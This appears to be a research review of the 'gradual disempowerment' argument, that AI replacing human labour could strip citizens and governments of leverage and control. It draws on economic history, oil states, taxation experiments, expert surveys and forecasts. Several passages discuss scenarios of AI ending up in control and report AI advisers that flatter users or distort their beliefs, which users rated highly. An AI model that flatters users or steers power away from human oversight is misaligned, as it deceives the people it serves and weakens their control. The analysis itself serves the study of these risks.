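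Davidson agrees that this would leave very few people with economic power, but he can't see how those few would lose it. Perhaps dozens of people control the leading AI companies and the most powerful states. If AI followed their instructions and was honest with them, it would warn them that they were about to lose control, and a group that small should be able to agree on how to prevent it. He guesses that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

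Kulveit replied that people nominally in charge of large institutions often serve the institution more than they direct it. Much of what happens in the United Kingdom is done in the king's name. Its tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, descends from offices that collected customs for medieval kings, who had a say in how to spend the money, but the present king has practically no say. Kulveit expects something similar if a government's AI systems serve the government as an institution, with human officials approving whatever the systems recommend. If the systems served the president personally, the result would be a dictatorship, which other officials and citizens would resist.

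Duvenaud argued in an interview with Robert Wiblin that owning nearly everything before an economic transformation doesn't guarantee owning much afterwards. His example was English aristocrats, who before the Industrial Revolution owned the land, had all the political connections and could see what was happening, yet mostly missed out on the new source of wealth.

Another participant in the discussion of Davidson's essay pointed out a flaw in the royal example. Opponents beheaded Charles I, overthrew James II and beheaded Louis XVI, and later British kings gave up their remaining powers knowing what had happened to the others. That looks more like a violent takeover than gradual disempowerment. In both examples, power also passed to other people, so they show that titles and property can stop giving their holders power, but not that an AI system could end up with it.

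One *Gradual Disempowerment* co-author gave a different answer, which doesn't require anyone to be deceived. Some people might knowingly accept a bargain in which they are rich and powerful for a hundred years and then their AI takes over. If enough people made such bargains, those who refused would fall behind. This could happen, but the argument assumes that those who refused couldn't catch up or band together, and Davidson doubts that assumption.

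Davidson's objection is therefore strong when applied to the leaders of states and AI companies, but much weaker when applied to everybody else. A citizen who owns almost nothing loses leverage whether power goes to a few shareholders or to machines. Even good investment advice may not help, since the most profitable companies may not be open to small investors. A participant in the same discussion noted that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI.

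This difference affects which remedies would work. Spreading ownership and breaking up monopolies would directly address the danger if it comes from a small elite, but dividing shares more fairly wouldn't give people control if nobody can effectively direct the AI systems.

### Would AI advisers strengthen citizens?

AI might also give citizens abilities that only companies and lobbyists have now. Davidson suggests that everyone could have an AI to represent their political interests. It might read a 900-page bill overnight, find the clause that affects its user's rent, and contact others who would lose from it. Kulveit and colleagues recommend something similar, which they call AI delegates, so the disagreement is over how well this would work.

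People might not choose advisers that tell them the truth. Political leaders already have access to excellent advice and often appoint bad advisers anyway. The strongest opposing argument Davidson could construct was that people would prefer AI that flatters them, and companies would stop offering AI that doesn't. He found this argument more convincing than he had expected but still thought the outcome unlikely, partly because AI has to be truthful wherever people can check its answers.

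Some evidence comes from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by researchers at Anthropic with Duvenaud and Raymond Douglas, another co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*. They used an automated tool to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's model Claude for ones that might lead users to believe false things, let the AI make moral judgments for them, or act against their own values. In some, users asked for complete romantic messages, with instructions on when to send them, and seem to have sent them word for word.

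Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a serious risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But users rated conversations with moderate or severe risks more highly than the average conversation, so a company that trains its models on user ratings could unintentionally encourage dependence. Moderate and severe risks also became more common in user feedback between late 2024 and late 2025, although the users who gave feedback may have changed.

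Sharma and colleagues studied individual conversations, mostly measured the potential for harm rather than harm itself, and did not measure how often AI made users better informed. Their study therefore can't show whether AI advisers weaken citizens on balance. The approval ratings do give reason to doubt that people will reliably notice and reject advisers that are bad for them.

Even a perfect adviser wouldn't restore the leverage that comes from being needed. An honest AI could tell a bookkeeper why an employer's offer was so low, but the employer would still have a cheaper alternative. Advice helps most where people have power they fail to use, as when millions of voters share an interest but don't know it.

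### Law and resistance

People would also still have laws, constitutions and habits of self-government. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes that AI agents act through legal entities with human owners, considers the objection that this would speed up gradual disempowerment. It answers that redistribution can deal with lost income and politics with the rest, because people will still be able to elect representatives and regulate AI.

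This is legally true, and no government has to repeal anything for it to stay true. But Kulveit and colleagues already assume that voting continues. They doubt that it would achieve as much once governments needed nothing else from voters, and pointing to the right to vote doesn't answer that doubt.

Drago and Laine take the point about law and custom more seriously. They accept that cultures and institutions have a great deal of inertia and that incentives don't determine everything, but argue that competition weakens this inertia. For example, bronze was scarce, so bronze weapons favored small warrior elites, and cheaper iron later favored large armies of ordinary people. A state that kept an older and kinder arrangement risked losing to one that didn't. The strength of this argument depends on how harsh the competition is, which neither work measures. Davidson notes that governments can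 regulate companies and that only a few states lead in AI, which should make it easier to agree on limits.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticizes Kulveit and colleagues for describing a society that slides toward catastrophe without serious opposition. He argues that their scenario contains only feedback that makes matters worse, whereas people interpret what is happening to them and organize, as the Luddites did when they broke textile machinery in 1811 and 1812. The workers whom AI threatens now include highly skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organize than the Luddites were. If redistribution or other measures don't soften the losses, he argues, organized conflict could develop between people who depend on the AI industry and people who have lost out to it.

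Jedlička also doubts that disempowerment would be global. The European Union has strong employment protections, the Chinese Communist Party controls how companies deploy AI, and the United States leaves more to the companies. These differences should lead to several different outcomes.

He is right that the scenario pays little attention to resistance, which makes any forecast of a smooth decline less believable. But he offers no evidence that resistance would succeed, and he acknowledges that the Luddites' direct impact was often short-lived. Timing could be decisive, because resistance has the best chance while a strike can still stop production and soldiers can still refuse to fire. A public that waited for severe harm might act too late. Differences between countries could also hurt as well as help. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if some countries give up the economic benefits of AI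 to protect human influence, the most powerful economies may be in the countries where people have the least influence.

### Organizations that change slowly

This could take a long time. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but at a pace set by people and organizations. For example, AI may well discover drugs faster, but clinical trials will still take years unless regulators change how they work. Narayanan and Kapoor earlier argued, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), that people should think of AI as a technology like electricity or the internet rather than as a separate, possibly superintelligent species.

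If they are right, a ministry could keep its human officials long after AI could do their jobs. This weakens the second premise, at least for some decades, because the state would still depend on people. Kapoor and colleagues describe existing institutions as an important source of stability, though one that needs serious reform.

The argument is compatible with slow change. Drago and Laine also expect AI's effects to build up gradually, with robotics holding back the physical economy, and they think the incentives would point the same way throughout. Delay gives people more time to act, but it could also make each step too small to provoke a response.

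Delays caused by human involvement preserve leverage only where the people involved can say no. An official who must by law sign every eviction order can refuse, which gives tenants some protection. But if the official has ten seconds for each order and no practical way to question the AI's recommendation, the signature slows the process down without protecting anyone. Kapoor and colleagues have good reasons for wanting to remove some bottlenecks, such as slow drug testing. If the gradual-disempowerment argument is right, it would be worth checking first whether a bottleneck also gives someone the chance to refuse.

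### Getting influence back

The last premise makes this an argument about catastrophe and not just decline. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives two conditions for permanent disempowerment: people have lost meaningful influence, and they have no realistic way to regain it. A country might meet only the first if AI ran most of its government but voters could still replace the systems and retrain the officials.

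Kulveit and colleagues think the second condition could follow from the first. Oppressive governments have always needed people, so they tended to collapse if they failed to meet people's basic needs. An automated state would not have that weakness. They regard a permanent loss of control over the future as an existential catastrophe even if nobody dies, which is why the 2025 conference version of their paper is titled *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*.

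Davidson draws the opposite lesson from the slow pace and would leave most of the work on a gradual loss until later. People would see the loss as it happened, and they would understand it better then than they do now, with more capable AI to help them. He contrasts this with a sudden takeover by AI, which people have to prepare for in advance because it might leave no time to respond.

That would be sensible if the warning came while people could still respond, but it might not. Wages can rise for years before they collapse, as in Korinek and Suh's simulations, so the public might see prosperity while its leverage was greatest. But irreversibility is the hardest of the five premises to test, because nobody has observed an institution that could do without people entirely. The paper gives reasons to expect irreversibility but no direct evidence of it.

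Kulveit and colleagues suggest first measuring the loss by tracking AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labor and capital, the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and how complicated legislation has become. They also want limits on AI's autonomy in some areas and faster, more representative democratic processes. They admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. One of their open research questions is how much influence people can lose before they can no longer recover it.

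## Whether political rights have depended on economic usefulness

Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments opened schools and extended the vote partly because they needed educated workers, motivated soldiers and taxpayers.

The claim that political rights have depended on economic usefulness could mean that being needed is *sufficient* for rights, so that people whom the state needs eventually get them. Indispensable people without rights are evidence against this. The claim could also mean that being needed is *necessary*, so that people whom the state doesn't need never get rights, or can't keep them. People who keep their rights after they stop working are evidence against this second version, which is the one the fear about AI mostly rests on.

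### Taxes in exchange for a say

The sociologist Charles Tilly traced the bargain between rulers and taxpayers to war. European armies came to cost more than kings could raise from their own lands, so kings taxed their subjects, who resisted until they got something in return. Representative assemblies grew partly out of this bargaining. The political scientist Margaret Levi explained in *Of Rule and Revenue* (1988) that even a ruler with soldiers has reason to bargain, because collecting taxes by force is expensive and people pay more willingly if they trust the ruler to keep the deal and expect their neighbors to pay too.

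Imagine a ruler who demands $100 from each of 1,000 households. By force, he collects $60,000 and spends $30,000 on collectors and guards. If he grants the taxpayers an assembly, he collects $90,000 and spends only $5,000 doing so, but the assembly directs a fifth of the government's remaining money to things he doesn't want. Then he finds oil worth $1 million a year. This is what he has left to spend as he likes:

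| | Taxes only | Taxes and oil |
|---|---|---|
| He collects by force | $30,000 | $1,030,000 |
| He grants an assembly | $68,000 | $868,000 |

The assembly more than doubles his money when he has no oil, but costs him $162,000 when he does, because it also gets a say over the oil revenue. In this example he stops wanting an assembly once oil brings in more than $190,000. The taxpayers can still hide their money as well as before, but the extra tax he would collect with their cooperation is less than the oil revenue he would give up. Revenue from taxing AI companies would have the same effect on his decision.

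The political scientist Deborah Boucoyannis objects that this account makes taxation sound too much like a contract. She emphasizes coercion and argues that representation developed where rulers were strong enough to tax the elites. If she is right, rulers' weakness explains less about the rise of assemblies than Tilly's account suggests.

### Two experiments with taxpayers

In 2015, a provincial government in the Democratic Republic of Congo lost a diamond-rich territory when provincial borders were redrawn and, according to its finance minister, 40% of its revenue. This was roughly the reverse of the ruler's discovery of oil. The government turned to a property tax that it had hardly ever tried to collect from ordinary residents of its capital, Kananga.

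Weigel (2020), in *The Participation Dividend of Taxation*, studied a 2016 tax campaign in which the government chose at random which neighborhoods its collectors would visit. The collectors went door to door, registered each property, wrote a tax number on the house and asked for the money. Most owners owed about $2, roughly a day's income for a typical household. Elsewhere in the city, owners were still supposed to pay at the tax ministry, which almost nobody did.

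The campaign raised the share of owners who paid from 0.1% to 11.6%. It also made people about five percentage points more likely to attend a town hall meeting or submit an evaluation of the government, an increase of 31%. Taking part cost the average participant about a day's household income in travel and time. Weigel measured participation an average of about eight months after the collectors' visits and found no sign that the effect was fading.

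Most comments at the meetings were demands for better services or a more inclusive government in exchange for paying tax. One resident complained that erosion threatened the neighborhood while the government did nothing, "so why should we pay?" People who had registered but not paid were especially likely to take part, which fits Levi's theory, since they still had a payment to withhold. But some who had already paid came too. The campaign also convinced residents that the government was more capable than they had thought, so they may have participated partly because complaining seemed more worthwhile.

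Paler (2012), in *How Revenue and Information Shape Citizen Political Behavior*, ran an experiment with 1,863 adults in 93 villages in Blora, an oil- and gas-rich district of Indonesia. One group earned 14,000 rupiah (about $1.40) for taking part and had to give 4,000 of it to the district government as a simulated tax. The other group earned 10,000 and paid no tax, so both groups kept the same amount. Canvassers told the first group how much of the district's budget came from taxes, and the second how much came from oil, gas and central government transfers.

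Of those who paid the tax, 81% wanted to learn more about how the district spent its money, compared with 76% of those who didn't. Taxpayers were also six percentage points more likely to use a postcard to tell the government to do a better job. They were no more likely to return a postcard at all, or to say they would contact officials or join a demonstration. In a second part of the experiment, canvassers told some participants that only about 30% of the budget went to programs and services for citizens. This lowered participants' opinion of the government about equally whether or not they had paid the tax.

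Paler published the experiment as *Keeping the Public Purse* (2013). Other researchers reran the analysis with the original data and code and reproduced seven of the eight claims they checked, according to FORRT, a project that tracks replications.

Both experiments support the idea that people who pay tax, or are asked to, expect more of their government, which is one part of the fiscal bargain. The effects are modest, and ICTD, a research center on taxation, points out that a first tax campaign can't show whether people stay engaged once taxes become routine. Neither experiment measured whether the government conceded anything, and neither removed a tax that people were used to paying.

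The Indonesian result also separates the public scrutiny that taxation encourages from the leverage it gives taxpayers, which normally go together. A government that lived on AI revenue could keep charging everyone a small tax, and people might watch its spending more closely as a result. But refusing to pay would give them no leverage, because the government wouldn't need the money.

### What oil does to democracy

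The fiscal bargain should be weakest in rentier states, which get much of their income from oil and similar sources. In 2001 the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that oil exporters were more authoritarian, including those outside the Middle East, even after he adjusted for income and several other differences. He considered three explanations. Oil money might let a government keep taxes low and buy support, it might pay for more soldiers and police, or it might make a country rich without the schooling and specialized jobs that help people organize. Of these effects, only low taxes bear directly on the fiscal bargain, because people who are taxed less may demand less representation in return.

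Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, reached the opposite conclusion. They suspected that oil-rich countries differed from others in lasting ways that researchers hadn't measured, such as their history or culture. To keep these differences from producing a false result, they collected data going back as far as 1800 and compared each country with its own past. They found no sign that oil made countries less democratic. When they examined 53 resource-reliant countries one by one, they judged that resources had helped democracy or made no difference in 45.

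Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalyzed the same data and argued that both sides were partly right. Before the 1970s, a handful of Western companies took most of the profits from oil in poorer countries. Governments then nationalized the industry or forced the companies to accept new contracts. From 1940 to 1980, countries with and without much oil became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without much oil became democratic more than twice as often as countries with it, and five times as often if only the larger producers count as oil countries.

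The disagreement comes from two choices of method. The first is whether to assume that oil had the same effect throughout the period. No country produced even $100 worth of oil per person before 1918, and only four did in 1949, compared with 49 in 2006. If oil had no effect for 175 years and then lowered a country's democracy score by one point for 30 years, the average effect over the whole period would be only 0.15 points, which a statistical test could easily miss.

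The second is what to compare an oil country with. Suppose one rises from 2 to 4 on a ten-point democracy scale while similar countries without oil rise from 2 to 7. The oil country is two points more democratic than it was, but it now trails the others by three. In their country histories, Haber and Menaldo compared oil countries with their own pasts, and Andersen and Ross are right that this can't show what would have happened without oil.

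The timing supports the rentier argument, because the important change in the 1970s was who received the oil money. It also suggests that the argument applies to AI only where the government receives the profits. If AI profits went to foreign companies that paid little local tax, a government would lose the revenue from its citizens' wages without becoming less dependent on them. It would resemble an oil country before nationalization more than a rentier state.

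But the timing doesn't isolate the effect of taxation, since the same money also paid for police and patronage. Six of the eleven countries that Andersen and Ross track as major producers from 1960 onward border the Persian Gulf, so events particular to that region could also account for some of the gap.

In a review, Ross (2015) finds robust evidence that oil makes authoritarian governments last longer. Schmoll and Swenson, in *Explaining Heterogeneity in the Political Resource Curse*, agree that oil stabilizes authoritarian rule but see no consensus on whether a political resource curse exists. *Position*, which proposes a token tax on AI, treats the curse as established, which is more than this research supports. The best evidence is about the survival of dictatorships, but many of the people worried about AI live in democracies and fear that those democracies will decay.

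Norway is the usual example of a country that stayed democratic despite its oil wealth. Norwegian men had gained the vote by 1898 and women by 1913, more than half a century before the country found oil in the North Sea in 1969. An elected parliament was already in place when the oil money came in, and it decided how to use it. Norway put much of the money into a public fund, and governments have mostly spent only the fund's expected return.

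Oil revenue is therefore not enough to destroy democracy. Bergougui and Murshed (2020) also suggest this with data from 100 developing countries, where oil appears to harm democracy if the analysis ignores the institutions those countries already had. Guyana, a newer producer, may be another example, since Swenson and Schmoll find in *Ballots over Barrels* that oil has not fundamentally transformed its politics.

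Norway's experience shows that established institutions can control an oil windfall, but not that they would survive if automation ended the country's need for workers. Norwegians kept their jobs and still pay high taxes, so their government gained oil revenue while continuing to depend on taxpayers.

### Soldiers and the vote

Mass armies let ordinary men bargain with their military service as well. *War and Endogenous Democracy* (Ticchi and Vindigni, 2008) models a ruling elite that needs conscripts to fight hard. The elite could promise them a share of the country's wealth after the war, but the conscripts may not believe it. Giving them the vote makes the promise credible, because they can then enforce it.

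Britain in 1918 fits this fairly well. About 40% of men could not vote before the war, and Parliament gave the vote to nearly all men over 21 and to servicemen from 19. Its treatment of women fits less well, because Parliament gave the vote to many women over 30, but the younger women who had done much of the work in the munitions factories had to wait until 1928.

In *Taxing the Rich* (2016), Scheve and Stasavage find that countries that raised mass armies for war increased their top tax rates much more than countries that didn't, while extending the vote had little effect by itself. They attribute this to the argument that if the state conscripted poor men to fight, it was only fair that the rich pay more tax. In the United States, the top income tax rate rose from 15% in 1916 to 77% in 1918.

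The mass army is the closest precedent for automation because technology later reduced the need for soldiers. In *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2014) studied 13 great powers over four centuries and concluded that railroads made huge armies practical and precision weapons later made them less useful. The United States lowered its voting age to 18 in 1971, partly because it was drafting 18-year-olds to fight in Vietnam, and they kept the vote after the draft ended in 1973.

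So a right can outlast the need that helped to create it. This is evidence against the idea that usefulness is necessary for political rights, but those 18-year-olds were still future workers and taxpayers. Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder future in which people also keep the vote but get less from it, and a harsher one in which the state may shut them out of government altogether. The top US income tax rate has since fallen to 37%. That would fit the milder future if the rate fell because governments no longer ask for mass sacrifice, but tax cuts have many other explanations.

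### Schools before democracy

Schooling is weaker evidence for the premise. Kulveit and colleagues, citing the political scientist Agustina Paglayan, describe public education as a response to states' dependence on their citizens. They also suggest that schooling helped South Korea and Taiwan become democracies two generations later.

Paglayan's own research suggests that states had less generous reasons for providing schools. *The Non-Democratic Roots of Mass Education* (2021), which uses data on 109 countries over 200 years, found that state-run primary schooling began, on average, almost a century before democracy. In three quarters of the countries, most people already had access to primary school when democracy arrived. Democratization expanded schooling in countries where most people had lacked it, but such countries were rare.

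*Education or Indoctrination?* (2022), which Kulveit and colleagues cite, found that governments in Europe and Latin America tended to expand primary schooling after civil wars. After Chile's civil war of 1859, the government built up schools in the rebel provinces to teach obedience. These states depended on their citizens not to revolt.

This complicates the prediction that governments would neglect schools once AI did most of the work. A government that wants obedient citizens would still have a reason to teach them, unless surveillance or AI-generated propaganda secured obedience at lower cost. Schools could therefore stay open while people lost influence, and enrollment would be a poor measure of whether the state still served them.

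### Indispensable people without rights

Slavery is the clearest evidence that economic usefulness does not guarantee political rights. In 1860 nearly four million people were enslaved in the United States, and the cotton many of them grew made up more than half of the country's exports. Slaveholders depended on their labor so heavily that they went to war to keep it.

Needing people's labor can even be a motive for taking away their rights. The economist Evsey Domar argued in *The Causes of Slavery or Serfdom* (1970) that where land is plentiful and workers are scarce, free workers can demand high wages or start their own farms, so landowners have a reason to force them to stay. In the wage formula from the bookkeeper example, the landowner uses force to remove the good outside option that scarcity gives workers. Colonial rulers also used force to get the labor they needed. In King Leopold's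 Congo, agents took hostages to make villagers gather rubber, which the colony couldn't obtain without the villagers' labor.

The changes in Black Southerners' rights after emancipation are even harder to explain by economic usefulness. During the Civil War, many enslaved people left the plantations, and nearly 200,000 Black men served in the Union army and navy. In April 1865 Abraham Lincoln said he would prefer to give the vote to some Black men, including "those who serve our cause as soldiers", and in 1870 a constitutional amendment barred states from denying the vote on grounds of race. But by the early twentieth century, Southern states had stopped most Black men from voting, even though cotton growers needed pickers throughout this period. Black Southerners won rights when they could leave or fight and had federal protection, and lost them after that protection ended.

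Cotton-picking machines spread through the South in the 1950s and 1960s, and Congress passed the Voting Rights Act in 1965, so Black Southerners regained the vote as planters' need for their labor was disappearing. Alston and Ferrie (1999) argue in *Southern Paternalism and the American Welfare State* that mechanization helped, because it gave planters less reason to oppose federal welfare programs that would have made workers less dependent on them. When the powerful coerce people because they need their labor, automation can remove that reason.

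That is the most hopeful precedent here, but it doesn't show that people can do without leverage, because the civil rights movement used plenty of it. Black passengers made up most of the ridership of the Montgomery buses they boycotted in 1955, and Black voters in Northern cities mattered to both parties. Machines had replaced only one kind of work in one region, and people could still withhold their fares, votes and labor elsewhere.

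The Gulf monarchies nearly reverse the premise. In Qatar, foreigners make up roughly nine tenths of the population and do nearly all the private sector's work, yet they have no political rights. Citizens, whose labor the economy needs much less, receive free health care and well-paid government jobs but have little say in how the country is run. The citizens resemble people who are disempowered in relative terms, while the migrants, like data workers, are needed but in a weak position.

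These cases suggest a narrower premise, that states concede rights to people who can *withhold* something the state needs. Enslaved cotton pickers were needed but had almost no safe way to refuse to work. This premise is consistent with the history of forced labor, and it still supports the fear about AI, because being free to refuse work gives people no leverage if nobody wants their work.

### Pensioners

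Retired people are a useful test of whether political rights depend on economic usefulness, because most of them do no paid work. According to the Census Bureau, 76% of citizens aged 65 to 74 voted in the 2020 US election, compared with 51% of those aged 18 to 24.

Older Americans gained political influence through Social Security, the public pension, rather than through being economically useful. In *How Policies Make Citizens* (2003), the political scientist Andrea Campbell showed that they had once been less politically active than younger people. Social Security gave them the income and free time to take part in politics and a benefit worth defending. They became more active as the program grew, and protested when politicians threatened to cut it. Poorer retirees, who depended on it most, were especially engaged.

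This is good evidence against a strict version of the premise, and it is directly relevant to payments for people who lose their work to AI. Kulveit and colleagues fear that such payments would make recipients dependent on the state. Social Security did make retirees dependent, but it also made them one of the most powerful groups of voters in the country.

Pensioners have advantages that a whole population without work might lack. They paid into the system for decades, so they can present their pensions as earned. They also live in a state that still needs younger workers and therefore has to keep a political system in which votes count.

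Greece shows what can happen when a government depends on outside lenders. From 2010 it borrowed from other European countries and the International Monetary Fund to avoid collapse, and repeatedly cut pensions to meet their terms. In July 2015, 61% of voters rejected the lenders' latest proposal in a referendum. Just over a week later, the government accepted terms that were at least as harsh, because it couldn't do without the loans. Greece still spent a larger share of its national income on pensions than almost any other country in Europe.

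## Surveys and joint statements: what experts have agreed to

No country has yet had AI do most of its work, so there is no historical record of how a government would treat its citizens in that situation. Researchers have therefore asked experts what they expect, and many experts have also signed joint statements. The surveys and statements show widespread concern about AI's effects on work and power, but they provide much less evidence about whether the experts have the same causes in mind.

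### A panel of 272 experts

In a *Delphi study*, experts answer the same questions in several rounds. Between rounds they read each other's anonymous answers and reasons, so they can clear up misunderstandings without deferring to whoever is most famous. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues ran three rounds between September and November 2025 with 272 people from 37 countries who work on AI risks.

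The study covered 24 risks, from toxic content to AI that pursues its own goals. For each risk, the experts spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm it might cause by 2030, from negligible to catastrophic. Someone who expected moderate damage but feared worse might put 60 points on the middle level, 30 on the next and 10 on the highest. The researchers described each level with examples from ten areas of harm. Examples of catastrophic harm were more than a million deaths, financial losses of $100 billion and the collapse of democracy worldwide.

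The experts gave one set of answers assuming business as usual, with no new measures against AI risks, and another assuming that governments and organizations made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts".

Two of the risks, which the study calls "inequality and unemployment" and "power centralization", are close to the subject of this report. Assuming pragmatic efforts, the experts gave each an average 11% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. Only three risks scored higher, at 12% each: dangerous AI capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and environmental harm.

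Under business as usual, the experts on average put power centralization at 18%, about the same as the 17% for competitive dynamics, the danger that a race between developers or states leads to unsafe AI. With pragmatic efforts, the figure fell to 7% for competitive dynamics but only to 11% for power centralization. The experts apparently thought such efforts would do less to prevent power centralization. One called it "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk", because the companies that develop AI are also best placed to capture its benefits. But these averages are imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 12% to 25% for the 18% figure, and the groups that rated the two risks only partly overlapped.

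Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the 11% figures do not represent the views of all 272. Sixty-six people claimed expertise in inequality and unemployment, and 80 in power centralization. People who specialize in a danger may be unusually worried about it. Saeri and colleagues add that subject experts in earlier research gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with a record of accuracy did.

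In one question, every expert chose from the whole list the three risks that concerned them most. Power centralization came second, but fewer than a quarter chose it. Only 27% chose the most popular option, weapons and cyberattacks.

The published results describe the panel by region, type of employer, gender and the risks that panelists said they knew about, but do not separate economists, ethicists and alignment researchers. Readers therefore cannot tell whether economists rated inequality and unemployment the same way ethicists did. Only two panelists gave Africa as their region, which suggests that the panel included few people close to Kenya's data-labeling industry.

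### What the 11% could mean

The definition of "inequality and unemployment" covers inequality that AI causes by, for example, automating jobs, making jobs worse, or "producing exploitative dependencies between workers and their employers". An economist thinking of layoffs, a union official thinking of the bookkeeper's pay cut, and a sociologist thinking of content moderators in Nairobi could therefore all give the same answer of 11%.

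Their agreement would disappear if they learned that AI would cause no net job loss. The economist might lower the estimate to 2%. The union official might leave it almost unchanged, since the bookkeeper never lost the job, and the sociologist would have no reason to change it. The study asked only for a probability and did not ask what would change it.

The severity scale adds to the uncertainty because none of its ten areas is employment. Experts who were worried about jobs had to express the loss in other terms, most obviously money. One panelist pointed out that if a million software engineers who earned $100,000 were out of work for a year, the $100 billion loss would count as a catastrophe on the scale, even if society as a whole came out ahead. A million people are about 0.6% of the US labor force. If the panel had applied the threshold this literally, its answer would probably have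 been far above 11%. Many experts probably imagined something worse, or subtracted the gains from the losses.

The scale's entry for democracy is the most natural fit for power centralization, and its top level includes "authoritarian lock-in". The two 11% figures could therefore refer to very different events, such as a year of job losses among programmers and the end of elections. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the levels may not be equivalent across areas of harm.

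The experts' written comments confirm that they had many different things in mind. The researchers published a selection, chosen partly for variety, so it shows the range of views but not how common each one was. On inequality and unemployment, one expert worried about clerical workers with little bargaining power and gig workers managed by algorithms. Another blamed cloud companies for giving scarce computer chips to big corporate clients instead of startups. A third argued that the company that adopts a chatbot, not its maker, should look after displaced call center workers, just as solar panel makers are not responsible for coal miners.

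Comments on power centralization were just as varied. One expert cited the growing weight of ten companies in the US stock market, and another expected AI fortunes to flow into land and housing until ordinary people could not afford them. Others feared that poorer countries would fall behind or that established AI companies would crush new ones. These concerns are all about power or wealth moving to particular owners, which is closer to *The Intelligence Curse*'s version of the leverage argument than to the possibility that nobody ends up in control.

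One expert used the phrase "gradual disempowerment" in a comment on a third risk, the loss of human agency, and put the chance of catastrophe at 10%, or 5% with pragmatic efforts. Readers would have to piece together the panel's view of the alignment researchers' argument from at least three categories.

To explain why some risks would persist despite precautions, Saeri and colleagues cite the argument by Kulveit and colleagues that power is widely spread today because economies and states need people. The panel did not vote on that explanation. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary for general readers, concludes from this explanation that if the risks come from replacing human labor or from concentrated markets, safeguards built into AI models may not be enough, and governments may also need labor protections and competition policy.

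Large employers rarely mention either risk in public. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) searched the annual reports and other documents of the world's 100 largest listed companies for the same 24 risks. Forty-one companies acknowledged discrimination, but only three acknowledged inequality and unemployment, and none acknowledged power centralization. This is weak evidence of what executives believe, because companies write annual reports for investors and mostly cover risks to the company. A company that expects to gain from cheaper labor has little reason to list unemployment as a risk.

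### Forecasts for 2030 and 2050

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) collected forecasts of the US economy in percentages and dollars, which leave less room for interpretation than levels of severity. The respondents were 69 economists, 52 people who work at AI companies or on AI policy, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of unusually accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took eight hours on average, which may be why only about 3% of the experts approached completed it.

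Participants first estimated the probability of three scenarios for AI's capabilities by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. In the moderate one, it can do almost all of those that take five days. In the rapid one, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks, and no freelance programmer, paralegal or customer service agent does better work. The economists gave these scenarios average probabilities of 39%, 47% and 14%.

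They then forecast the economy twice over, first according to their overall expectations and then assuming each scenario in turn. These are the economists' median answers, with household income adjusted for inflation:

| | Recent level | 2030, overall | 2030, rapid AI | 2050, overall | 2050, rapid AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly GDP growth | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Adults working or looking for work | 62.6% | 61% | 59% | 58% | 55% |
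| Labor share of income | 55.5% | 54.3% | 52% | 50% | 45% |
| Wealth held by the richest tenth | 71.2% | 73.2% | 75% | 75% | 80% |
| Median household income | $80,600 | $84,000 | $87,000 | $93,200 | $100,000 |

Even with rapid progress, these economists do not expect anything unprecedented. The US economy grew faster than 3.5% a year after the Second World War, and wealth was about as concentrated in the late 1930s as they expect it to be in 2050. The most common reason they gave for expecting so little change from such capable machines was that new technology spreads slowly, as electricity and personal computers did.

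The economists forecast nearly the same unemployment rate in 2050 whether AI progress is slow (5%) or rapid (6%). But their median forecasts imply that about 56 of every 100 adults would have jobs with slow progress, compared with about 52 with rapid progress. Most of that difference comes from people leaving the labor force, who don't count as unemployed because they are no longer looking for work. Karger and colleagues put the number of jobs lost to AI at around 10 million.

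The forecasts also imply that most of the extra growth would not go to the typical household. With rapid progress, the economy would be about 25% larger in 2050 than in the economists' overall forecast, but the median household would be only 7% richer. The AI specialists expected a more extreme version of this pattern. Their median forecast for 2050 was for growth of 5.3% a year, a labor share of 40%, and a household income of $95,000, an income lower than the economists expected from a slower-growing economy.

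None of these forecasts measures influence, so they can't show whether the economists expect what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. An economist could expect a labor share of 45% and still believe that voters would have as much power as they have now.

The medians also don't show how unsure the economists were. Their combined answers for 2050 under rapid progress give roughly a one-in-seven chance that fewer than 45% of adults would be working or looking for work, which would mean tens of millions of people had left the labor force.

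The probabilities of the three scenarios may already be out of date. A related panel that answered the question in February 2026 thought rapid progress more likely than this survey's participants had, though its economic forecasts were nearly the same.

### Disagreement about what capable AI would do

Karger and colleagues tested the economist Tom Cunningham's 2025 claim that people disagree about AI's economic future because they disagree about how good AI will get, and they came to the opposite conclusion. If Cunningham were right, economists and AI researchers could agree on how the economy works and differ only about how good AI will get.

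An invented example shows how the two kinds of disagreement differ. Two economists agree that 55% of adults would be in the labor force after rapid progress and 59% otherwise, but one puts the chance of rapid progress at 7% and the other at 20%. Their overall forecasts are 58.7% and 58.2%, only half a point apart. About half of the real economists put the chance of rapid progress between 7% and 20%.

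Another two put the chance of rapid progress at 14%, but their overall forecasts of labor force participation are nearly five points apart. One expects 60% of adults to be in the labor force after rapid progress and 61% otherwise, while the other expects 50% and 57%.

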